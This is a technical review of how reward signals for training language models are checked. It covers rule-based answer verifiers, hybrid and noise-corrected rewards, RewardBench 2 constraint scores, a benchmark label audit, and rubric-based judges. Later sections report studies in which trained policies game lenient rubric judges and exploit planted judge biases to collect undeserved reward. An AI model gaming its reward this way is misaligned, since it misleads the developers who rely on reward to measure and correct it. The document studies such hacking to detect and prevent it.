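In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models re-examined these rejections, and both judged about 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one that was wrong.

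The 38.5% is therefore the share of rejected responses that were correct, while a false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. The two can differ greatly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker rejects 100 of those along with all 200 incorrect ones. A third of its rejections are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is 12.5%. The wrongly rejected responses make up 10% of all 1,000, and Cai and colleagues' 10.4% is likewise a share of all responses. If 300 of their 500 responses were correct, the false-negative rate was 17%.

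The Big-Math figures give a rough lower limit on how often Prime Verifier rejects correct responses. With four responses to each of 250,000 problems, there were about a million responses. If the checker had accepted every response outside the 226,000, and all of those were correct, it would have rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct responses, or 10%. The true rate must be higher, because some of the remaining responses presumably had no boxed answer and some were wrong.

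### Recall falls as models improve

Huang and colleagues measured the false-negative rate. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label which were correct. Its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000 responses. The team reports precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) and recall (the share of correct responses that a checker accepts). The false-negative rate is one minus recall.

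On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three rule-based checkers in the study had precision above 99%. Their recall averaged 86%, so they rejected about one correct response in seven. The lowest recall, 78%, was on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder training sets.

Math-Verify's recall also depended on which model wrote the responses, averaging 92% for two reasoning models and higher for weaker models. The team attributes this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to compare. A rule-based checker may therefore become less reliable as the policy it is used to train improves. Such a checker can do much worse outside mathematics. Math-Verify's recall was 47% on a set of general science questions.

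Xu and colleagues used a language model to label the false negatives from Big-Math by cause, with seven classes and 31 subtypes. The most common class is language differences, where the response or the reference answer contains ordinary words. Next is formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

This ranking qualifies Xin's conclusion that trivial tidying would fix most failures. Xin's audit excludes answers surrounded by extra words, because whether a checker should handle them depends on its specification. In real responses, these extra words cause more false negatives than stray spaces do, and deleting punctuation won't fix those errors.

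### Rules first, then a model

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, so a natural remedy is to trust their acceptances and have a model re-examine only their rejections. If the rules have recall a, and the model recognises a share b of the correct responses that the rules reject, the combined recall is

$$a + (1-a)\,b$$

With a at 86% and b at 50%, this gives 93%.

Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this way. TinyV, also with 1.5 billion parameters, is used the same way after Prime Verifier. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 labelled examples to answer only "True" or "False", so it adds only about 6% to the time needed to train a policy. Huang and colleagues' checker writes out its reasoning and added 25.7%.

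Both teams, and later Cai and colleagues, trained policies by reinforcement learning with and without the second check. The scores are average accuracies on each team's own selection of mathematics benchmarks.

| Team and policy | Rules alone | Rules, then a model |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% |
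| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% |
| Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% |

Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 10 points, with the largest on their own benchmark of 250 questions, chosen because their answers are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.6% to 68.7% on that benchmark. On the other three, it gained only 0.2 points on average, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.6. The team scored those three with Prime Verifier, which would miss any improvement in answers whose form it can't parse.

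In Cai and colleagues' runs, the second check lowered the average for three of the four policies. But they sent only a random tenth or so of the rejected responses to TinyV, so most false negatives went uncorrected. Two identical correct answers could also receive different rewards if TinyV re-examined only one of them. Their results are therefore weak evidence against re-examining every rejection.

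Putting the rules first doesn't protect against the model's false positives. The rules reject nearly every incorrect response, so the model checks nearly all of them, and any it accepts get a reward. The effect is larger when the policy answers fewer questions correctly, so a hybrid checker that looks safe on easy questions can give many undeserved rewards on hard ones. Suppose the rules have 86% recall and never accept a wrong answer, and the model accepts half of the correct responses it checks and 5% of the incorrect ones. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, the hybrid checker accepts 744 correct responses and 10 incorrect ones, for a precision of about 99%. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 93 correct responses and 45 incorrect ones, and precision falls to 67%.

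The 5% figure can also change during training, because a policy can learn to produce outputs that a model-based checker wrongly accepts. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't predict how well it will resist this. Huang and colleagues recommend using only rules wherever the rules already have high recall.

Another remedy is to give the model tools. Without them, a language model has to do long division in text to compare 448/15625 with 0.028672. A tool-using checker, such as Feng and colleagues' CoSineVerifier, can pass the division to a program. The tool makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model still has to decide what to calculate and whether the question allows a decimal.

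### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues leave the checker as it is and adjust the reward. Let ρ₀ be the checker's false-positive rate and ρ₁ its false-negative rate, and let R be the checker's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Their backward correction replaces R with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of incorrect responses (ρ₀ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ₁ = 0.2). An accepted response then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, for a correct response and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0, for an incorrect one. These are the rewards a perfect checker would give. As ρ₀ + ρ₁ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected rewards vary much more.

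The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by ρ₁ and the update for a rejected response by ρ₁ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The multiplier averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and −0.7 for an incorrect one. Training therefore makes incorrect responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely even though their own updates average zero. The team estimates ρ₁ during training from the rejections that TinyV overturns.

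Standard GRPO would undo the backward correction. The correction only shifts and scales the rewards, and standardising them within each group cancels both changes, which leaves the advantages as they were. Subtracting the group average would also remove the constant by which the forward weights differ from the original verdicts. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the standardisation and pass the corrected values directly to the update.

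In a test with artificial errors at ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.4% without correction, 31.1% with the backward correction and 31.6% with the forward correction. It averaged 31.8% when trained on error-free rewards. With real checkers, the forward correction combined with TinyV beat rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points on the four policies in the table above.

Both formulas assume that errors are random, so that every correct response has the same chance of rejection whatever its content. Most of the errors described so far do depend on content. For example, if a checker accepts every correct fraction and rejects every correct decimal, and a policy writes 20% of its correct answers as decimals, then ρ₁ is 0.2 and ρ₀ is 0. The backward correction then gives every correct fraction a reward of 1.25 and every correct decimal a reward of 0. The average over correct answers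 is 1, as intended, but the policy still learns to avoid decimals.

The team did test errors that depend on format, with a false-negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others, such as decimals. Both corrections still helped, raising the average from 17.6% to more than 31%. But correct decimals in this test earned a reward more than half the time, whereas a rule that can't parse decimals rejects all of them.

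The error rate is also hard to estimate, because a rate measured on one policy and one set of questions may be badly wrong for another. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the rule-based checker rejected about 93% of the responses, judging by how many the team sent to TinyV, and TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it received. These figures imply a false-negative rate of 78%, far above what the same team's count of 52 in 500 would suggest.

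## Instructions with precise constraints

A constraint is a requirement in the prompt on how the response must be written, such as a word limit. A response can meet or break it whatever its content. Unlike general helpfulness, which is a matter of degree, a constraint is either met or broken, so a single "but" breaks "Answer without the letter u". Likewise, an answer of 0.35 in the cycling example breaks "Give the answer as a percentage".

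In an example from Malik and colleagues, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses trace the word to the Greek *politikos* and explain it about equally well. The correct response ends each sentence with an emoji. One of the incorrect responses has three sentences but puts all three emojis after the last sentence. Its content is good and it has enough emojis, so a judge can detect the error only by checking their placement.

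### How RewardBench 2 tests constraints

Malik and colleagues created the 160 prompts in the Precise Instruction Following domain by adding a constraint from the benchmark IFBench to each user question. IFBench has 58 kinds of constraint, each with a checking function, a short program that tests whether a response complies. The team made sure by hand that each constraint suited its question, since a rule about naming variables, for example, makes sense only for programming. They also dropped the strictest rules about individual words, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because these tended to ruin the response.

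Five strong language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses. Nobody told them to break the constraints, so the wrong responses are natural failures, unlike many in the factuality domain. The checking functions sorted the responses by whether they met the constraints, and the team grouped one compliant response with three that broke them. The team then checked by hand that meeting the constraints hadn't made the right response worse in other ways.

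A checking function for the emoji constraint could split the response into sentences and look up the last character of each in a list of emojis. Splitting the text is the difficult step, because the developer first has to decide what counts as a sentence. If the function starts a new sentence after every full stop, it assigns each emoji to the following sentence and rejects a response that complies.

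### Scores

The table shows some of the results for mid-2025 models. The last column uses the rough conversion between one-of-four and pairwise accuracy given earlier.

| Judge | Type | Right response picked out of four | Approximate pairwise accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 66.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 61.9% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 57.5% | 80% |
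| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 54.4% | 78% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 50.0% | 75% |
| Malik and colleagues' 8B Llama model | Scalar | 44.4% | 71% |
| Malik and colleagues' 70B Llama model | Scalar | 41.9% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 41.9% | 68% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 35.0% | 62% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, 18 scored between 35% and 55%, and all 21 scored lower in this domain than in any other. With only 160 prompts, a score has a standard error of almost four points. The top model got 106 prompts right and the second got 99, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

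Overall scores from 2026 suggest that the strongest judges have improved on constraints. The *Open Rubric System* judge averaged 90.7% across six domains. If it had scored only 66.3% on constraints, it would have needed to average 95.6% on the other five. The best mid-2025 scores in those five domains, each from a different model, average 92.6%. If the 2026 judge only matched them, it scored about 81% on constraints. That would be a large improvement, but it is an inference from a self-reported average.

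In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter reward model on IFEval, an older set of prompts with checkable constraints. The model chose correctly among several responses to a prompt 62.9% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the RewardBench 2 figures, because the proportion of compliant responses differs. A good overall score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't guarantee good choices on IFEval. In Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment, RewardBench 2 scores predicted results on IFEval less well than they predicted results on most of the other tests.

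### Why judges miss broken constraints

Malik and colleagues didn't test why scores in this domain are so low, but in their results a larger base model didn't raise them. Trained on the same two preference collections, their reward model based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 41.9%, and the one based on the 8-billion version scored 44.4%. With their own Tulu models as the base, accuracy also fell, from 38.8% for the smaller model to 36.9% for the larger. These results don't establish that larger models do worse, because the differences are small enough to be due to chance and the team tried more training settings on the smaller models before picking the best.

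Larger reward models may do better when trained on far more data. In Skywork's second generation, scores rose from 45.6% to 66.3% between the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and from 46.3% to 50.0% between the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion.

A common explanation for the low scores is that the violation is a small part of the text. One forbidden letter in a 300-word answer leaves almost everything else unchanged, and a scalar model has to reflect both that letter and the rest of the answer in a single number. This is conjecture, since none of these studies varied response length while holding the violation fixed. It also fits some constraints less well, since a response that leaves out the required emoji after nearly every sentence breaks the rule throughout.

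Another explanation is that counts and positions are hard to determine. To find the fifteenth sentence, a judge must count the sentences, and a scalar model has to do this internally because it writes nothing down. The Gemini models, which can reason in writing before they answer, scored higher than every scalar model in the list except one. But Claude Opus 4, another generative judge, did no better than the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. Testing this explanation properly would require separate scores for constraints that involve counting and constraints that don't, but Malik and colleagues publish only one score for the whole domain.

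The training data may also be a cause, because few preference pairs depend on such details. When two responses differ in accuracy, clarity and length, a labeller's choice seldom depends on the position of one word. This too is conjecture, since nobody has counted how many pairs in the Tulu or Skywork collections depend on a constraint, but indirect evidence suggests that training matters. Skywork's first reward model on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, scored 42.5%. Its successor on the same base, trained on 26 million, scored 66.3%. The gain could come from pairs about constraints, from the number of pairs, or from closer tuning to public benchmarks.

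The base model's earlier training also seems to matter. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from both the raw and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B. In both families, the reward model built from the raw version scored 36.2%, compared with 44.4% for the one built from the instruction-tuned version. A model already trained to follow instructions may be better at recognising when a response breaks one.

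Wang and colleagues' experiment with uncertainty suggests that the reward model makes many of these errors with low uncertainty. Dropping the 30% most uncertain choices raised accuracy by 6.2 points on mathematics problems but by only 1.4 points on IFEval. If the model had detected the violations but been uncertain how much to penalize them, dropping the uncertain choices should have helped more. The small gain is consistent with a model that often doesn't detect the violations at all.

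### An audit of the labels

Some of the low scores may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, which Land had helped build. They had 114 models from 2023 to 2026 answer 20,986 test items and looked for items on which stronger models were marked wrong more often than weaker ones.

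Item response theory, developed for human examinations, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version used here, the probability that a model with ability θ agrees with an item's label is

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the probability of agreeing with the label changes with ability. That probability is c for very weak models and d for arbitrarily strong ones.

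Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the better models generally did better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1, agreement rises towards certainty as ability increases. With d = 0, it falls towards zero. For example, with c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0, a weak model at θ = −2 agrees with the label 44% of the time and a strong one at θ = 2 only 6% of the time. If ℓ is the average log-likelihood of the models' answers under each fit, the audit flags an item when

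$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1) > 0$$

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it fitted. GPT-5.4 then checked the labels by reading arguments that strong models had given for and against each one. It judged that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items.

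The audit covered only some of the prompts in five of RewardBench 2's six domains and left out the sixth, Ties. Land and Bikel manually reviewed the items with Δℓ above 0.05.

| Domain | Prompts in the audit | Flagged | Share of fitted prompts | Δℓ above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 112 | 23 | 21% | 8 |
| Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% | 20 |
| Focus | 407 | 42 | 10% | 22 |
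| Math | 149 | 13 | 9% | 7 |
| Safety | 337 | 24 | 7% | 6 |

Many problems arose because the rule for making labels captured only one aspect of quality. In the Focus domain, the response marked right stays on topic, whatever else is wrong with it. For a question about dyes in brain scans, the response marked right wrongly says that two kinds of scan use a contrast agent, while one marked wrong drifts to other organs but is medically accurate. In Factuality, a user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The response marked right objects that Venus is hot, and one marked wrong describes the imaginary planet. In Safety, the response marked right refuses, on copyright grounds, to write a *Game of Thrones* script.

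A wrong label also remained in Math, even though the original team had checked every prompt by hand. The response marked correct confuses the constants c and C in an equation, and every generative model in the audit preferred another response. The statistical method had excluded this item because it requires disagreement between models. Land and Bikel found it by inspecting the unanimous cases.

### Two disputed constraints

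One flagged prompt in the instruction-following domain requires a grammatical analysis with the word "aside" in the fifteenth sentence. The response marked right uses the word in the fifth item of a list headed "Additional Notes". A response marked wrong has a numbered list that jumps from 14 to 16, with the "aside" sentence where item 15 belongs. Land and Bikel conclude that this response complies and the label is wrong. Their conclusion holds only if each numbered item counts as one sentence. The checking function evidently counted differently, and the prompt doesn't specify how to count sentences.

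GPT-5.4, the audit's labeller, made a mistake on another prompt, which asks for at least ten single-word palindromes of five or more letters. None of the four responses does this. By Land and Bikel's count, the response marked correct has seven valid palindromes and a rejected one has eight. The flag was therefore justified, but GPT-5.4 upheld the label when it checked the flag, apparently because it relied on other models' faulty counts.

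The response marked right also includes "Rottor", a misspelling of "rotor" that reads the same backwards. A program that only reverses the letters would accept it and count eight palindromes in each response. To reject it, the program needs a list of real words.

Land and Bikel also report the opposite failure, in which the label is right but strong models prefer a more fluent response that follows the constraint less closely. This weakens the audit most in the instruction-following domain. The method assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right, but if strong models share a weakness at counting, their shared errors look like wrong labels. The 23 flagged prompts therefore need rechecking, and some of their labels are probably correct.

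### How far corrected labels could move the scores

Let f be the share of prompts with a wrong label. On those prompts, suppose a judge picks the response marked right at rate g and the truly best response at rate h. Correcting the labels then changes its score by

$$f\,(h-g)$$

If all 23 flags are right, f is 23/112, or 20.5%, so a score could move by up to 20.5 points in either direction. If only the eight with Δℓ above 0.05 are right, f is 7.1%.

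Correcting the wrong labels in benchmarks that test judges would probably lower the highest-scoring judge's score the most. Across these benchmarks, that judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with 78% of the labels the audit identified as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may include benchmark items, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Skywork hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes those items. A judge could also agree with wrong labels because it learned the same rule of thumb that produced them.

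The next table applies these rates to the instruction-following domain. It assumes that whenever a judge rejects a wrong label, it picks the response that is actually best. The last column is for a hypothetical reward model that currently scores 45%.

| Wrong labels | Highest score a perfect judge could get on the present labels | Skywork model after correction (now 66.3%) | Typical reward model after correction (now 45%) |
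|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 112 | 93% | 62% | 47% |
| 23 of 112 | 79% | 55% | 50% |

The Skywork model's lead of 21 points would shrink to about 16 in the first case and 5 in the second. The changes in this domain alone would lower its average over all six domains by at most about two points. These figures are rough because the agreement rates come from several benchmarks, many of which offer only two responses. Some flagged prompts also have no single best answer, and a careful developer would remove them rather than relabel them.

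Even in the second case, a typical reward model would pick a wrong response half the time. Bad labels can explain part of the gap between the best judge and the rest, but not why most judges do so poorly.

### When a program should replace the judge

A program should check every constraint it can, because it applies the same definition every time and uses almost no compute. For example, one line of code can check whether a response contains the letter "u". The best scalar model in the 2025 table still picked a wrong response on a third of the prompts, although a program can judge most of the prompts once its developer has defined the terms.

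A program settles only the part of an instruction that its developer can state exactly.

| Instruction | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the letter u | Every character | Whether the response answers the question |
| End every sentence with an emoji | The end of each sentence, once "sentence" is defined | Whether the emojis suit the text |
| Include ten palindromes | Spelling, length and number, with a word list | Whether they fit naturally |
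| Give the answer as a percentage | The percent sign on the final answer | Whether the value is right, which an answer checker can test |
| List three advantages | The number of items | Whether each one is an advantage |
| Use a friendly tone | Only substitutes, such as exclamation marks | Whether the tone is friendly |
| Keep to what is relevant | Only substitutes, such as shared keywords | Whether the content is relevant |

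A constraint check can't replace a judgment of content, since an empty response would satisfy an instruction to avoid the letter u. When an instruction covers both form and content, a program can test the form while a learned judge assesses the rest. Developers can also use checking functions as rewards in training, with partial credit for responses that meet only some of the constraints.

Checking tone or relevance requires a learned judge or a person, because both depend on what the words mean to a reader. A program can easily compute a substitute, such as the number of exclamation marks, but a policy trained on it would learn to add exclamation marks.

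The program also has to test the right constraint. RewardBench 2 added its own constraints and already had a function to check each one. A real user may write "keep it short, three bullets at most", and somebody has to turn this into a limit of three list items and decide whether "short" adds anything. A language model can do this translation, but if it requires exactly three bullets, the program will reject every response with two. In a training set, that mistake affects every response to the prompt, so the translation is worth checking by hand once before training begins.

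## Judges that write out their reasoning and score against rubrics

When no program can check whether a response follows an instruction, a developer needs a learned judge. One kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique and verdict one token at a time, and a short program then extracts the verdict, such as "Response B is better", from the text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes a mixed type that writes a critique and then outputs a number directly.

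Writing out its reasoning could help a judge because each token becomes part of the input for the next. On the cycling question, the judge can write that 14 divided by 40 is 0.35, or 35%, and compare this with the response's 40%. It can also number the sentences of a response until it reaches the fifteenth, or list the prompt's requirements and check them one at a time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that without written reasoning, scalar models tend to learn surface features that correlate with the label.

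However, the critique can itself contain a miscount, and the verdict may not follow from it. *RightDiff* (2026) similarly describes general-purpose language models used as judges without special training as "prone to stylistic shortcuts" because they apply no structured procedure.

### Comparing scalar and generative scores

The table compares a leading scalar model with a leading generative one on three domains of RewardBench 2, as of mid-2025.

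| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Math | 77.6% | 89.8% |

Gemini got 22 more of the 183 mathematics prompts right than the scalar model did, a gap of about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The scalar model leads by nine points on factuality and by 18 points at picking out the on-topic response, while its lead on constraints is small enough to be chance. These scores are evidence that Gemini is better at judging mathematics, but not that generative judges are better in general.

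These results don't establish that writing out the reasoning caused the difference, because the two models also differ in size, base model and training data. Land and Bikel's audit suggests that familiarity with public benchmarks may have raised Skywork's scores, while each generative score is the better result of two prompting methods. Of the six language-model judges among Malik and colleagues' 21 leading models, only the two Gemini models beat Skywork in mathematics. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9%, and LMUnit, the best judge of factuality, scored 72.7%. Gemini's own mathematical ability may therefore matter as much as the written steps. A cleaner test would be to train one base model on one set of preferences, with and without written reasoning.

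In 2026, generative judges took the lead overall on RewardBench 2, with the help of much larger models. Scalar models still do well on long answers, taking most of the top places on *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), where many strong generative judges got only middling scores. Mathematics was again a weakness, with most scalar models getting only about 70% right.

Newer results are hard to compare because scoring methods differ. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 prompt into three pairwise comparisons and counts the prompt as correct only if the judge gets all three right. It also uses only the Math and Safety domains, so its total isn't comparable with the official average.

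### Branch-and-rethink

Jiao and colleagues designed branch-and-rethink, their October 2025 reward model with the high RM-Bench score, around the idea that a judge trying to cover every criterion examines none of them closely. They analysed the critiques of an earlier reasoning judge and found that it wrote only a little about each of many criteria. Branch-and-rethink judges a pair of responses in two passes.

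In the first pass, the model picks a few criteria (2.5 on average on RM-Bench) from a fixed list of nine, including factual accuracy, logical reasoning and safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second pass, it rereads both responses with these notes and chooses a winner. The instructions for this pass set priorities by task type, so that correctness comes before clarity when accuracy matters most. On the cycling question, the first pass might flag the arithmetic behind 40%, and the second would redo the division.

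The team trained the model with GRPO. A correct choice earns 0, a wrong one −10, and a verdict in the wrong format −100. The reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. When the team removed the format penalty, so that the reward depended only on the choice, the model learned to skip the reasoning and its accuracy fell.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average | Seconds per judgment |
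|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 78.8% | 0.25 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Generative, one pass | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% | 10.3 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 8B | Generative, two passes | 91.0% | 85.0% | 71.8% | 82.6% | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | Generative, two passes | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% | 84.2% | 15.9 |

RMB, the third benchmark, measures agreement with preference labels. The scalar model still scores highest on the original RewardBench, while the two-pass judges gain the most on RM-Bench, which tests whether style overrides correctness.

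The team also trained versions without parts of the design. Without the second pass, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points on RMB. With a generic second pass that didn't build on selected criteria, it lost up to 2.8 points. Combining both passes in one instruction also lowered the scores, so the extra text doesn't fully explain the gain. Three or four passes did worse than two, perhaps because the model starts to find errors that aren't there. These comparisons are more informative than those between unrelated judges, but they can't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning because every version does some of it.

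### A rubric for the percentage question

A rubric moves the choice of criteria from the judge to the developer. Suppose the cycling question says "Give your answer as a percentage". The developer could use three criteria: the answer has the right value in any notation (weight 5), its final form is a percentage (weight 3), and the response shows its working (weight 2). If s is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is

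$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

| Response | Value | Form | Working | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14/40 = 0.35 = 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| 35%, with no working | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| 14/40 = 0.35 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| 0.35%, with working | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| 40%, after several tidy steps | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

The separate verdicts show why 0.35 lost points, and the developer can drop the second criterion when a question doesn't specify the answer's form. But the two wrong answers still earn half the reward. A policy that can't do the division can earn that half by adding a percent sign and some steps.

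The wording of the criteria matters too. A criterion such as "Shows its working" doesn't require the working to be right. "Divides 14 by 40 and gives 35%" combines two requirements, and a judge may give full credit to a response that meets only one.

Despite these problems, a rubric can provide a better reward than its benchmark accuracy suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

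### Credit for partly met criteria

Judges vary widely in how often they give credit that a response hasn't earned. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, compared several judges with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges scored responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, giving a separate verdict on each criterion.

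| Judge | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The errors are shares of all criteria, and the judge agreed with the panel on all other criteria. The judge wrongly credited a larger share of unmet criteria than of all criteria, because unmet criteria are only part of the total.

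The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and measured the share of these credits that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

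Even the first of these figures, 39%, is far above the weak judge's 10.3% error rate on medical criteria in the table. Training favours whatever raises the reward, so the judge's mistakes are more common among the policy's gains than among its responses in general. A judge that looks acceptable on a fixed set of responses can therefore be a poor source of reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 undeserved credits occurred, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds:

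- In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied but didn't state, or left out a required supporting point.
- In 29%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

The grading instructions already told the judge to return "true" only if a response met every part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria would help with the first kind of error, but not with most of the others. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each kind.

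The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training, so they didn't reveal the problem. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

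A developer can also study exploitation by giving a judge a known bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of its eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Policies took longer to find biases that were less related to the task.

### Extracting values before judging them

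In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave as few decisions as possible to a judge. They train a model to answer questions about images, such as what a chart shows. When a criterion concerns a definite value, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. A language model still judges the other criteria, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1.

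The extractor isn't given the target, because it might copy "35%" from the target when the response says "0.35". Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, because a model that could work out the answer from the image might credit a response that never states it. The team also doesn't allow judgments as extracted values, so a rubric can't have the extractor answer yes or no on whether a description is correct and then have a program check for "yes".

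Some criteria are essential, and a response earns nothing if it fails one of them or only partly meets two. If the value were essential in the cycling example, 40% and 0.35% would each earn 0 instead of 0.5.

Before applying this rule, the method spreads out close scores within each group of responses. If three responses score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on a criterion, all above the pass threshold, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This makes small differences affect training, but it also makes the result of the rule for essential criteria depend on the other responses in the group. A response that scores 0.91 on two essential criteria gets full credit on both if every response in the group scores 0.91. If the other two responses score 0.95 and 0.99 on both criteria, each 0.91 becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met, and the response earns nothing.

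The method raised average scores across 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on three training sets, compared with rewarding only the final answer. The gains are consistent but modest. For both methods, the team reported the saved version of the model with the best average on those same benchmarks, so the scores themselves are probably somewhat optimistic.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse responses, because it doesn't penalise faults missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it.

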